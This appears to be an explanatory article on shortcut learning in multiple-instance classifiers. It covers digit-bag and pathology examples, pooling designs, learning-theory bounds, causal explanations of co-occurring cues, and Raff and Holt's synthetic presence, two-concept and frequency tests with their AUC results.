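# Shortcut learning in multiple-instance classifiers

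## Classifying bags of instances from a single label

Multiple-instance learning (MIL) is a kind of machine learning in which each training example is a set of items, called instances. The set is called a bag, and only the bag as a whole has a label. A classifier learns from labelled bags to predict the labels of new ones. *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, by Foulds and Frank, traces the idea to a 1997 paper on drug activity. A molecule can take several shapes, and the working assumption was that it smells of musk if and only if one of those shapes binds to a particular site. The molecule was the bag, its shapes were the instances, and whether it smelled of musk was the label.

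Much of the current interest comes from pathology. A microscope slide of tissue, scanned at full resolution, takes up gigabytes, which is too much for a graphics processor's memory. The system in *An Asynchronous Federated Learning Platform for Lung Adenocarcinoma Grading* (2026) therefore cuts each slide into thousands of patches of 256 by 256 pixels. The slide is a bag, the patches are its instances, and the grade of the tumour is the only label. Pathologists could outline the relevant cells on every slide, but that takes a lot of time, whereas a single diagnosis for the slide often already exists.

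It is hard to check what a model has learned from real slides because nobody has marked which patches decide the label. A toy problem avoids this. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, made bags from MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Each bag is a random set of these images and is positive if it contains at least one 9. They picked 9 because it is easy to mistake for a 4 or a 7. Anyone who looks at a bag can tell what its label should be and which digit decides it.

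### Rules that connect instances to the label

The digit bags follow what the field calls the standard assumption: a bag is positive if and only if it contains at least one positive instance. Suppose a bag has $K$ instances with hidden labels $y_1, \dots, y_K$, each 0 or 1. The bag label $Y$ is then

$$Y = \max_{k} \, y_k .$$

A negative $Y$ determines the label of every instance in the bag, while a positive $Y$ implies only that at least one instance is positive. If a bag of ten digits is negative, all ten hidden labels must be zero. If it is positive, the hidden labels could be any of 1,023 patterns of zeros and ones, since only all zeros is ruled out. The two bag labels are therefore not interchangeable. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, give the example of an infected computer, where one malicious program is enough to make the machine infected and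 no number of harmless programs makes it clean again.

Negative bags are therefore very useful in training. Ilse and colleagues point out that a negative bag of 100 digits supplies about eleven examples of each digit other than 9, all known to be negative. With just 50 training bags, their best-known model reached an AUC of 0.768 when bags held ten digits on average and 0.996 when they held a hundred. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive bag gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.) Larger positive bags also tend to contain more 9s, which presumably explains part of the improvement too.

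Plenty of real categories do not fit the standard assumption. Foulds and Frank use photographs of beaches. No single segment of the picture makes it a beach: sand alone could be a desert and water alone could be the open sea, so the rule has to require both. A threshold rule generalises this by asking for enough of each of several concepts. If $c_k$ is the number of instances in the bag that belong to concept $k$, and $t_k$ is the minimum for that concept, then

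$$Y = 1 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad c_k \ge t_k \ \text{ for every } k .$$

"At least two 9s and at least one 3" is a rule of this kind. The beach rule sets both minimums to one, and the standard assumption uses a single concept with a minimum of one. A rule can also set maximums, so that too many instances of some concept make the bag negative.

All of these rules depend only on the composition of the bag, meaning which instances it contains and how many of each. A neighbour rule also depends on how the instances are arranged. In *Multi-Attention Multiple Instance Learning*, Konstantinov and Utkin (2021) placed six to twelve digits in a row and labelled the row positive if a 9 stood next to a 3, in either order. The rows 9, 3, 1, 7 and 9, 1, 3, 7 have the same composition, but only the first is positive. In another of their datasets, a bag is positive if it contains a 9 with no 3 beside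 it. Adding a 3 next to the only 9 therefore turns a positive bag negative, which the standard assumption never allows.

Neighbour rules matter in real tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* that the amount of tumour in a slide is a matter of composition, while gland formation and the boundary between a tumour and the tissue around it depend on arrangement. Neighbours can also matter for statistical reasons. In *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning*, Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2025) designed bags in which any one relevant instance is ambiguous, but several adjacent ones together give a much stronger signal.

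The true rule for a problem is the condition that decides the label, and the target is the instance or group of instances that satisfies it. In the neighbouring-digits task, the target is the pair of digits, not the 9.

### Encoder, pooling and classifier

Modern MIL models have three parts. An encoder turns each instance into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. A pooling step combines many instances into one vector or one score for the bag. A classifier turns a vector into a score, usually a probability of the positive label. Training adjusts these parts so that the predicted probabilities match the labels of the training bags as closely as possible. Because training uses the labels only after pooling, it can correct how the model treats a single instance only through the pooling step.

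Developers of slide classifiers now commonly leave the encoder out of this training. They take a foundation model, a large network already trained on a great many images, and keep it frozen. The encoder in the lung cancer system was trained on more than 350,000 slides and outputs 1,536 numbers per patch. Developers then use the slide labels to train only the pooling and the classifier.

The parts can go together in two orders. Write $f$ for the encoder, $\sigma$ for pooling and $c$ for the classifier. A model can pool the vectors and then score the result, or it can score every instance and then pool the scores:

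$$\hat{y} = c\big(\sigma(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_K))\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma\big(c(f(x_1)), \dots, c(f(x_K))\big).$$

Harvey and colleagues call these embedding-aggregation and prediction-aggregation. Scoring instances before pooling gives every patch its own score, which a doctor can look at. However, according to Ilse and colleagues, the instance classifier may be poorly trained because it has no instance labels to learn from, and its errors then affect the prediction for the bag. Pooling the vectors first lets the classifier weigh the contents of the bag jointly.

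The simplest forms of pooling are the maximum and the mean. Let $h_k$ be the vector for instance $k$ and $h_{km}$ its $m$-th entry. Then the pooled vector $z$ is

$$z_m = \max_{k} \, h_{km} \qquad \text{or} \qquad z = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k .$$

The maximum is taken separately for each entry of $z$, so different instances can supply different entries, and only the largest value in each entry affects $z$. The mean weights every instance equally, which dilutes rare ones. For example, a single 9 among a hundred digits gets one per cent of the weight.

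Both of these are fixed in advance. Ilse and colleagues proposed a weighted average in which the weights are learned, and this is attention pooling:

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(s_j)}, \qquad s_k = w^{\top} \tanh(V h_k).$$

Here a learned matrix $V$ and a learned vector $w$ turn each instance's vector into a single number $s_k$. The exponentials make these numbers positive, and the division makes them add up to one, so the attention weight $a_k$ is instance $k$'s share of the average. For example, if three instances have $s$ values of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A gated version multiplies the tanh output, entry by entry, by a second learned function with values between 0 and 1. The gate is there because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs, which might limit the relations the weights can express.

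Ilse and colleagues compared the designs on their digit bags, with the following test AUCs for bags of ten digits on average:

| Model | 50 training bags | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score instances, then maximum | 0.553 | 0.745 | 0.979 | 0.986 |
| Score instances, then mean | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.694 | 0.712 |
| Maximum of vectors, then score | 0.713 | 0.914 | 0.968 | 0.986 |
| Mean of vectors, then score | 0.695 | 0.841 | 0.953 | 0.984 |
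| Attention pooling, then score | 0.768 | 0.948 | 0.970 | 0.986 |

Attention has an advantage when there are few bags, but the advantage disappears by 500 bags. Only the mean of instance scores never catches up, probably because training pushes the average score of a positive bag towards 1. When only one of ten digits is a 9, the average can get close to 1 only if the other nine digits also score high. Averaging vectors avoids this problem because the classifier is applied after the averaging and can respond to a small trace of a 9.

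Many designs more elaborate than attention pooling have appeared since 2018, but it is still in use. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026), a study of brain and spinal cord tissue, uses the gated version as a standard choice that is still competitive with newer ones. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) bases the finding in its title on stomach slides. The choice of pooling still matters because it affects which wrong rules a model can learn.

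Maximum, mean and attention pooling all give the same output when the instances are shuffled. This is obvious for the maximum and the mean, and Li and colleagues give a short argument for attention. The number $s_k$ depends only on the vector of instance $k$, and the denominator is a sum over all instances in the bag, which does not depend on their order. Each instance therefore keeps its weight wherever it appears, and the weighted sum has the same terms in a different order. *Deep Sets* (2017) gives a general recipe for order-independent models, which is to transform each item separately, add up the results and apply a further network to the total.

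Ignoring the order of the instances suits the standard assumption and threshold rules, because order doesn't affect the label. It doesn't work for neighbour rules, at least when each vector describes only one digit. The rows 9, 3, 1, 7 and 9, 1, 3, 7 then produce the same pooled vector and so the same score, regardless of training. The vectors therefore need to include information about position or neighbours before pooling. Konstantinov and Utkin add this information by attaching to each digit's vector a weighted average of the vectors next to it.

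A model that ignores the order of patches can still use their spatial arrangement, a distinction Li and colleagues are careful to make. For example, a model may receive the patches together with a graph of which patches touch. Listing the patches in a different order and relabeling the graph to match does not change the output, nor should it, because the tissue is the same. Moving the same patches to different places on the slide changes which pairs the graph connects, so the output can change. Only a test can show whether it does in a trained model.

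### Shortcuts

A classifier can do well on its test data and still have learned the wrong rule. In the usual example, a network is trained to recognise cows from photographs that mostly show them on grass, so it can get most of its training pictures right by detecting grass. It will then do well on new photographs of cows in pastures but fail on a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave this behaviour its common name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from them.

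In a bag, other instances can play the role of the grass. A contextual cue is anything in the bag that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The cue is harmless until a model relies on it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) likewise distinguishes a correlation in the dataset from a shortcut, which exists only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation.

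Overfitting is a different failure from shortcut learning, though they are easy to confuse because in both the model has learned something unhelpful from its training set. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples, such as the exact pixels of certain photographs. It does badly on new photographs of the same kind, so testing it on held-back data reveals the problem. That test won't reveal a shortcut if the held-back pictures also show cows on grass, because a model that detects grass will score just as well on them as on the training pictures. A larger dataset gathered in the same way probably wouldn't help either, since most of its cows would also be standing on grass.

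Random errors also differ from shortcut errors. A model that mistakes a badly written 4 for a 9 will label some negative bags positive, even though it may have learned exactly the right rule. These mistakes depend on the handwriting, not on what else is in the bag. A model that relies on a shortcut misses targets that appear without the cue and labels bags positive when they contain the cue but no target.

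Summary scores can sometimes show the difference. Accuracy is misleading when one label is rare. If 10% of bags are positive, a model that calls every bag negative is 90% accurate. For this reason Konstantinov and Utkin also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of bags called positive that are positive) and recall (the share of positive bags that the model finds). The model that calls every bag negative has an F1 of zero. AUC is even more informative when the test data reverse the cue, so that it accompanies the negative bags. A model that has learned nothing usable scores near 0.5, while a model that scores well below 0.5 must consistently rank positive bags below negative ones. Raff and Holt conclude that a model has learned the cue if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 on the reversed data.

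## Why the true rule and a co-occurring cue can fit the same bags

Suppose a classifier has to learn which photographs contain a spoon. Each photograph is a bag, the objects in it are the instances, and the label indicates only whether the photograph contains a spoon. Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, imagine that every photograph with a spoon also has a fork, and that no photograph without a spoon has a fork. The rules "contains a spoon" and "contains a fork" then both label every training photograph correctly. A better algorithm would not help, because the labels would be the same if the target were forks.

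Most real cues are less perfect than this. Let $T$ be the target, which decides the label, and let $C$ be a cue that is present in a share $p$ of positive bags and a share $q$ of negative ones. If half of all bags are positive, the rule "$C$ is present" has

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{p + (1 - q)}{2}.$$

Suppose a fraction $p$ of positive bags and a fraction $q$ of negative bags contain the cue. The fork has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so the cue rule is 100% accurate. With $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.05$, its accuracy is 95%. Among 1,000 training bags, half of them positive, 25 positive bags lack the cue and 25 negative bags contain it. These 50 bags contradict the cue rule, while no bag contradicts the true rule.

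The training data can single out $T$ only if some negative bags contain the cue and some positive bags lack it. If no negative bag contains the cue, the rule "$T$ or $C$" fits all the training data, however many positive bags lack the cue. If every positive bag contains the cue, "$T$ and $C$" fits all the training data, however many negative bags contain it. The standard assumption that a single positive instance makes a bag positive excludes "$T$ and $C$". But a network that pools vectors before scoring them doesn't have to satisfy this assumption, so it can still learn the rule.

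### An easy cue against a half-learned target

Early in training, no model recognises $T$ perfectly. One that did would score 100% with the true rule, so the 50 exceptions should be enough to distinguish that rule from the cue. Suppose instead that a half-trained detector misses 5% of targets and raises a false alarm on 2% of other instances. Suppose also that each positive bag contains exactly one target, that the detector's errors are independent, and that the model labels a bag positive if the detector fires on any instance in it.

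The model gets a negative bag of $K$ instances right only if the detector stays silent on all $K$. It gets a positive bag wrong only if the detector misses the target and also stays silent on the other $K - 1$ instances, because a false alarm elsewhere in the bag produces the right answer by luck. The accuracy is therefore

$$A(K) = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\,0.98^{K} + 1 - 0.05 \times 0.98^{K-1}\Big].$$

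In bags of 10, the model gets 81.7% of negative bags and 95.8% of positive bags right, or about 89% overall. In bags of 50, it gets 98.1% of positive bags right but only 36.4% of negative ones, and overall accuracy falls to about 67%. The detector is just as accurate on each instance, but a larger bag gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. A model that follows an easily recognised cue still scores 95%, so at this stage the wrong rule has the lower error.

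To match the cue rule at the same miss rate, the detector would have to cut its false alarms to about one in 190 instances for bags of 10, one in 900 for bags of 50, and one in 18,500 for a slide of a thousand patches.

These numbers depend heavily on the cue being easy to recognise. If the model had the same 5% and 2% error rates for $C$ as for $T$, the cue rule would score only 85% in bags of 10, worse than the true rule. A colour tint that affects every patch of a slide is probably much easier to recognise than a single odd cell, because the model can average the evidence over the whole bag.

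The other assumptions matter too. Real false alarms tend to cluster. A detector that mistakes one type of cell for the target will raise most of its false alarms in bags that contain such cells, so it misclassifies fewer negative bags than it would if its errors were independent. A model can also require stronger evidence in large bags, though it will then miss more targets. Putting more targets in each positive bag would barely help, because even a model that got every positive bag right would have an accuracy of 68% in bags of 50.

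Large bags can also weaken a cue if it is an ordinary object that turns up by chance. If each instance in a negative bag has a 1% chance of being the cue, $q$ is about 10% for bags of 10 and 39% for bags of 50. The comparison above holds $q$ at 5% for both sizes, which suits a tint or a scanner mark better than an object such as a fork.

Evidence from outside MIL supports the general idea, with exceptions. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) says that ordinary training favours a strongly correlated attribute if it is also relatively easy to learn. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that models tend to use the shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the cue, as they are for the half-trained detector.

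*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports an experiment in which a shortcut label became easier to learn as its correlation with the true label increased. In another test, on bird photographs, a network trained from scratch at first learned one shortcut label faster than the true label. It learned another shortcut label, which depended only on whether the background was water, more slowly than the true label.

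Results for sound recordings are also mixed. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), classifiers learned to detect a target sound from training clips in which a second sound accompanied it. Removing the second sound at test time lowered recall for applause with laughter, birds with wind, cars with male speech, and liquid with female speech. It made no significant difference for dogs with a ticking clock.

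As the detector of $T$ improves, the true rule eventually fits the training bags better than the cue rule. The model may still not switch, because a model that already follows the cue gets most of its training bags right and has little error left to learn from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that very large networks may simply memorise the training examples that lack the shortcut. In the example above, a network could memorise the 50 exceptional bags, reach zero training error and still use the cue on every new bag.

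### Accuracy on new bags

The formula for the cue rule applies to any set of bags once $p$ and $q$ are known for that set. The following table compares four rules on three kinds of test data, with equal numbers of positive and negative bags and perfect recognition of both $T$ and $C$:

| Rule | Accuracy | Same source ($p = 0.95$, $q = 0.05$) | Cue independent of label ($p = q = 0.5$) | Association reversed ($p = 0.05$, $q = 0.95$) |
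|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | $1$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $C$ | $(p + 1 - q)/2$ | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| $T$ or $C$ | $1 - q/2$ | 97.5% | 75% | 52.5% |
| $T$ and $C$ | $(1 + p)/2$ | 97.5% | 75% | 52.5% |

The cue rule scores 50% whenever $p$ equals $q$, however common the cue is. For rules that output only yes or no, AUC equals the accuracy in this table if a tie between two bags counts as half. The cue rule therefore has an AUC of 0.05 on the reversed data.

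The mixed rules are harder to diagnose. On reversed data, both have an AUC of 0.525, which suggests a model that has learned almost nothing, even though both involve perfect recognition of the target. "$T$ or $C$" never misses a target but labels nearly every negative bag positive, while "$T$ and $C$" produces no false positives but misses nearly every target. Inspecting the misclassified bags therefore reveals which rule a model has learned, even though the overall score is the same.

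The cue rule scores 95% again on a held-out test set from the same source. Using that set to choose between models can make matters worse, because a model halfway to the true rule scores 89% or 67%, lower than the one that follows the cue. Bell and Wang (2026) observe in their literature review, *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, that researchers typically investigate spurious correlations only when the test set happens to expose the failures they cause.

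### What learning theory guarantees

Theorems about when a learner can succeed from bag labels do not necessarily rule out this kind of failure, although they may seem to at first. Most of them use PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which requires that, for any chosen tolerance, a learner given enough examples is very likely to find a rule whose error is below that tolerance.

Blum and Kalai's classic result, in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (1998), assumes that all instances are drawn independently from one distribution. If every instance is given the label of its bag, a target always gets the correct label, because any bag that contains one is positive. A non-target gets the correct label only if the rest of its bag contains no targets. This happens with probability $u^{K-1}$, where $u$ is the share of all instances that are non-targets and $K$ is the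 bag size. With $u = 0.95$ and bags of 10, the probability is 63%, so 37% of non-targets are wrongly labeled positive.

These errors go in one direction only and are equally frequent for every kind of non-target. Blum and Kalai proved that any rule that can be learned despite such one-sided noise can also be learned from bags. Their result applies widely, because every problem known to be efficiently PAC-learnable is also known to be learnable with one-sided noise, although nobody has proved that this must be so (Diochnos, Sloan and Turán, 2012).

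Independence also removes the cue, because a 3 is then no more likely to appear in a bag with a 9 than its overall frequency implies. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, regard the independence assumption as very limiting, since a bag usually describes a complex object with internal structure. They allow any distribution over bags, so instances may depend on each other in any way, but the learner must still know how instance labels combine into a bag label.

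Their main results concern the number of training bags. The VC dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way, and the more flexible the rules are by this measure, the more examples a learner needs. If the rules for instances have VC dimension $d$, and bags hold at most $K$ instances, the VC dimension $d_K$ of the resulting rules for bags satisfies

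$$d_K \le \max\{16,\; 2d \log_2(2eK)\},$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. Going from 10 to 1,000 instances per bag multiplies the logarithm by only 2.2, so much larger bags need not require vastly more training bags.

This guarantee covers bag error on the same distribution as the training data. With a tolerance of 5%, the rule "$C$ is present" meets it when $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.05$, and with a perfect cue it meets any tolerance. Sabato and Tishby say they don't try to classify instances, which is impossible in general. For example, if every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance, all bags are positive and their labels can't be used to tell the two apart. Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, applied this distinction to neural networks: a model that can't learn to classify bags can't learn to classify instances either, but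 a model that can learn to classify bags may still be unable to learn to classify instances.

Sabato and Tishby's bound grows slowly with bag size, which is consistent with the fall from 89% to 67% in the worked example because the bound is about how many bags the learner needs, while the example is about how accurate the detector has to be. Doran and Ray prove that if a model calls a bag positive whenever any instance looks positive, the bag error is at most the largest bag size times the instance error. Guaranteeing 95% accuracy on bags of 50 this way requires an instance error of at most 0.1%.

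Doran and Ray also identify a condition missing from the fork example, that at least some share $\gamma$ of each non-target's appearances must be in negative bags. If the cue appears at most once in a bag, its share is $q/(p + q)$, which is 0.05 in the running example. Apart from a logarithmic factor, their bound on the number of examples grows in proportion to $1/\gamma$. The value of $1/\gamma$ is 20 for the cue and 2 for an object equally common in positive and negative bags, so the cue makes the bound about ten times larger. The bound is infinite if the cue never appears in a negative bag.

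The proof relies on an unusually strict way of choosing a rule. The learner considers only rules that get every negatively labelled instance right, and picks the one with the fewest errors on positive labels. A single fork in a negative photograph therefore eliminates every rule that treats forks as positive. Ordinary training minimises average error, so the same photograph counts as only one mistake among thousands. However, under the strict method, one mislabelled photograph could eliminate the true rule.

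In a simulation from an earlier paper, *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*, Doran and Ray (2014) gave each instance its bag's label and trained a more ordinary learner, a support vector machine, on the result. With enough data, it could rank instances with an AUC of 0.95. But when $\gamma$ was 0.1 and all non-targets were equally noisy, its accuracy never reached 50.2%.

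In the running example, the best score for an instance under this training is the share of its appearances that are in positive bags, which is 1 for the target and 0.95 for the cue. These scores correctly rank the target above the cue, but any threshold below 0.95 accepts both. A model that takes the maximum over instances would give a negative bag containing the cue a score of 0.95.

### The scene as a common cause

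The theorems take the distribution of bags as given. A causal account explains where the association comes from, and therefore when it is likely to break. Forks don't cause spoons. Both tend to appear in photographs of a laid table, so the scene $S$ is a common cause:

$$C \leftarrow S \rightarrow T \rightarrow Y.$$

This is enough to produce the figures used above. Suppose half the photographs show a laid table, and spoons and forks each appear in 97.4% of these and 2.6% of the others, independently of each other within each group. Then 95% of photographs with a spoon have a fork, and 5% of photographs without a spoon do. Among photographs of laid tables alone, forks are equally common with and without a spoon, so $p = q$ and the cue rule does no better than chance when positives and negatives are equally weighted.

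The arrows also show what would happen if someone changed the picture. Adding a spoon to a photograph without one changes its label, while adding a fork does not. Bell and Wang point out that ordinary training data is collected without anyone making such changes, so the model is exposed only to the association.

In a well-known medical case, a model was supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several American hospitals but learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token's position differed slightly between hospitals. The hospital is the common cause, since it determines where the token goes and is also correlated with how common pneumonia is among the patients scanned.

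*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world from those that come from how the data were collected. Waterbirds spend more time near water than other birds do, so even a random sample of bird photographs would contain that correlation. If a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbirds, the correlation comes from how the photographs were collected, and adding photographs from other sources could remove it.

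A cue can also accompany the label without a common cause, because the target itself can produce the cue. For instance, a tumour may alter the tissue around it. A model that relies on the altered tissue will still fail when something else, such as an infection, alters tissue in the same way.

In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause, here the scene or the hospital. Machine learning papers often use the word for the cue itself, such as the fork or the token. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends using the term only in its causal sense. Bell and Wang found that very few of the papers they reviewed defined spurious correlations causally.

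In *Interventional Multi-Instance Learning with Deconfounded Instance-Level Prediction*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2022) base a training method on a causal diagram of MIL. Their confounder is the context of the bag, such as the colour and texture that patches from one slide share. The context affects what each instance looks like, and it also affects the output through the information that the bag's instances share. They found that models gave similar scores to all the instances in a bag, including the irrelevant ones.

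The output in Lin and colleagues' diagram is the model's score rather than the true label, so the diagram shows how an instance's surroundings influence a prediction. The diagram of the laid table shows how a cue and a label come to be associated. Lin and colleagues don't treat all influence from the surroundings as harmful. For example, a television is more likely than a wild animal to appear in an indoor scene, and their method is designed to keep that kind of information.

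## How the pooling step limits which wrong rules can be learned

When two rules fit the same training bags, the design of the model can still exclude one of them. Suppose a model gives each instance a score and takes the maximum as the score of the bag. Let $s(x)$ be the score of instance $x$. If someone adds a new instance $x'$ to a bag $X$, the bag's score becomes

$$\max\Big(\max_{x \in X} s(x),\; s(x')\Big) \;\ge\; \max_{x \in X} s(x).$$

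With max pooling, a bag's score is the highest score of any instance in it, so adding an instance can raise the bag's score but never lower it. The model therefore can't learn the rule "positive unless the photograph contains a fork", because adding a fork to a positive photograph would have to lower its score.

A model that pools vectors before classifying them can learn that rule easily. Suppose the second entry of each instance's vector is 1 for a fork and 0 for anything else, and the model pools by taking the maximum of each entry. The pooled entry $z_2$ is then 1 if the photograph contains a fork and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier

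$$c(z) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(10 z_2 - 5)}$$

gives 0.993 to a photograph without a fork and 0.007 to one with a fork. Adding an instance still can't reduce any entry of $z$, but the classifier can put a negative weight on an entry. The absence of a fork then counts as evidence for the positive label. Mean and attention pooling allow this too, with different weights.

Scoring the instances first is not enough to prevent this. If the model averages the instance scores, one very low score lowers the whole bag's score, and the same can happen with an attention-weighted average. Even taking the maximum does not rule it out if an instance's score depends on the rest of the bag. In Konstantinov and Utkin's model, each digit's vector includes information about its neighbours, so an extra digit could lower the score of the digit next to it.

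A model can also pool vectors and keep the guarantee if it takes the maximum of each entry across the vectors and uses a classifier whose output never falls when an entry rises. Raff and Holt point to malware detectors with a similar constraint, in which a feature can only count as evidence that a file is malicious, so an attacker can't hide a malicious file by adding harmless content. The popular neural networks for MIL had no such constraint, and Raff and Holt built three synthetic datasets to test whether this mattered.

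### The presence test

The simplest of the three datasets tests the standard assumption. Each instance is a vector of 16 random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution. There are four kinds of instance, including a conspicuous one that Raff and Holt call poison:

| Kind of instance | Mean of each entry | Variance | In training | At test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 1 | All bags | All bags |
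| Target, spread out | 0 | 3 | Positive bags | Positive bags |
| Target, shifted | 1 | 1 | Positive bags | Positive bags |
| Poison | −10 | 0.1 | Negative bags | Positive bags |

A positive bag contains one to four targets. According to the paper's text, the two kinds of target never appear in the same training bag, but its pseudocode chooses each target's kind by a separate coin toss, so a bag can contain both. The rule to be learned is the same either way.

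Every negative training bag contains one poison instance and no positive training bag contains any. The rules "contains a target" and "contains no poison" therefore both fit the training data, but poison is much easier to recognise. The 16 entries of a background instance sum to 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The sum averages 16 for a shifted target and −160 for poison, which are four and forty standard deviations from the background mean.

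At test time, the poison moves to the positive bags, so each positive bag contains at least one target and one poison instance, while the negative bags contain only background. The target rule still labels every bag correctly, but the poison rule labels every bag wrongly. A model fails if its AUC is above 0.5 on the training distribution and below 0.5 on the test distribution. The training condition matters because a model that has learned nothing can score slightly below 0.5 on the test distribution by chance.

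Raff and Holt trained each neural network for 20 passes over 100,000 bags and tested it on 10,000. Two of the networks have names that differ only in capitalization. The older one, mi-Net, scores each instance and takes the highest score. MI-Net combines information from all the instances and then applies an unconstrained final layer. MI-Net's AUC fell from 1.000 in training to 0.000 at test. The same happened to attention pooling, a graph neural network and TransMIL, which uses a transformer to share information between instances before the final classification.

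These four models also had a test accuracy of 0.000. They ranked bags with as many as four targets below bags containing only background, so whatever they had learned about targets affected their rankings less than the poison did.

The two networks that take a maximum, mi-Net and CausalMIL, did much better. CausalMIL is a more recent model that infers a label for each instance using a probabilistic model of how the data arise. Both had a test AUC of 1.000, up from training AUCs of 0.998 for mi-Net and 0.999 for CausalMIL. The slight improvement makes sense because, for fixed instance scores, removing the poison from negative bags can't raise their maximum score, and adding it to positive bags can't lower theirs.

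A seventh network, based on a Hopfield network (a kind of associative memory), had an AUC of 0.495 in training and 0.488 at test. It doesn't meet Raff and Holt's own criterion for failure, although they count it among the failures. It still fit the training bags poorly when they changed the number of layers and the model size, so its result isn't evidence of a shortcut.

The problem occurs outside neural networks too. Raff and Holt also tested seven older methods based on support vector machines. Two of them, NSK and STK, measure the similarity between whole bags, and both had a training AUC of 1.000 and a test AUC of 0.000. Two others, mi-SVM and MI-SVM, are designed to satisfy the standard assumption and had a test AUC of 1.000.

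Jang and Kwon offer a theoretical explanation for these results. They prove that a model that pools instance scores can learn to classify instances if the instances in a bag are independent, and that a model that pools vectors isn't guaranteed to. But targets and poison never share a training bag in the presence test, so the instances in its bags are not independent. The inequality for the maximum explains the results more directly. Jang and Kwon's conditions also allow attention-weighted averages of instance scores, which an added instance can lower.

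### Why passing proves little

SIL (single-instance learning), an older method, ignores the standard assumption by design and gives every instance the label of its bag, as Doran and Ray did in their simulation. It still passed the presence test, with an AUC of 0.998. MICA, which isn't designed to enforce the assumption either, scored 1.000 after training on only 200 bags. Raff and Holt conclude that a failure shows that something is wrong with an algorithm, but that a pass doesn't certify it as correct.

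A model that takes the maximum can't be expected to fail the presence test, even if its instance scores are random. A positive test bag contains background, like a negative one, plus targets and poison. The extra instances give it more chances of a high score, so its maximum tends to be at least as high as a negative bag's, and the expected AUC is at least 0.5. This probably helps explain why SIL passed, since an instance classifier's bag score is usually its highest instance score. mi-Net's pass is informative only because its AUC was 1.000.

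A model can also use the poison without its test AUC falling below 0.5. The rules "contains a target and no poison" and "contains a target or no poison" both label every training bag correctly. At test, the "and" rule labels every bag negative and the "or" rule labels every bag positive, so both have an AUC of exactly 0.5. Raff and Holt's proof that a failing model must have learned the poison rule covers only the two simple rules. A real network that learns a mixture like this produces graded scores, so its AUC might end up on either side of 0.5. MissSVM, an older method, had an AUC of 1.000 in training and 0.551 at test, so it passed, but it can hardly have learned the target rule properly.

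Later work has not always kept these caveats. *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on older benchmarks and describes those that passed the presence test, including SIL and MICA, as valid.

### Two tests of threshold rules

The other two datasets use a threshold rule, under which a bag is positive if it contains at least one instance of kind A and at least one of kind B. Raff and Holt consider any model that fails the presence test invalid for threshold rules too, because the standard assumption is a special case of such rules.

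In the two-concept test, the entries of A are close to 2 and those of B are close to 3. Each negative bag contains one A or one B, and each positive bag contains one to four of each. Every bag also contains one to ten background instances. The shortcut is the same as before, with poison in every negative bag during training and in every positive bag at test.

The frequency test has no poison. It uses two kinds of target: A, whose entries are close to 2, and B, whose entries are close to −2. During training, negative bags contain one or two copies of either A or B, while positive bags contain one or two copies of each, so positive bags tend to contain more targets in total. The rule "at least three targets of any kind" correctly classifies every negative training bag and 75% of the positive ones, which makes it 87.5% accurate in training. At test, the negative bags contain 35 to 40 copies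 of a single kind, so this rule misclassifies all of them.

The AUCs of the neural networks on all three tests were as follows, with the training value before the arrow and the test value after it:

| Model | Presence | Two concepts | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 0.998 → 1.000 | 0.999 → 0.000 | 0.744 → 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 0.999 → 1.000 | 0.745 → 0.500 | 0.752 → 0.602 |
| MI-Net | 1.000 → 0.000 | 0.807 → 0.827 | 0.992 → 1.000 |
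| Attention pooling | 1.000 → 0.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.999 → 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 1.000 → 0.000 | 0.949 → 0.000 | 0.998 → 1.000 |
| Graph network | 1.000 → 0.000 | 0.997 → 0.678 | 0.995 → 0.000 |
| Hopfield | 0.495 → 0.488 | 0.540 → 0.503 | 0.493 → 0.515 |

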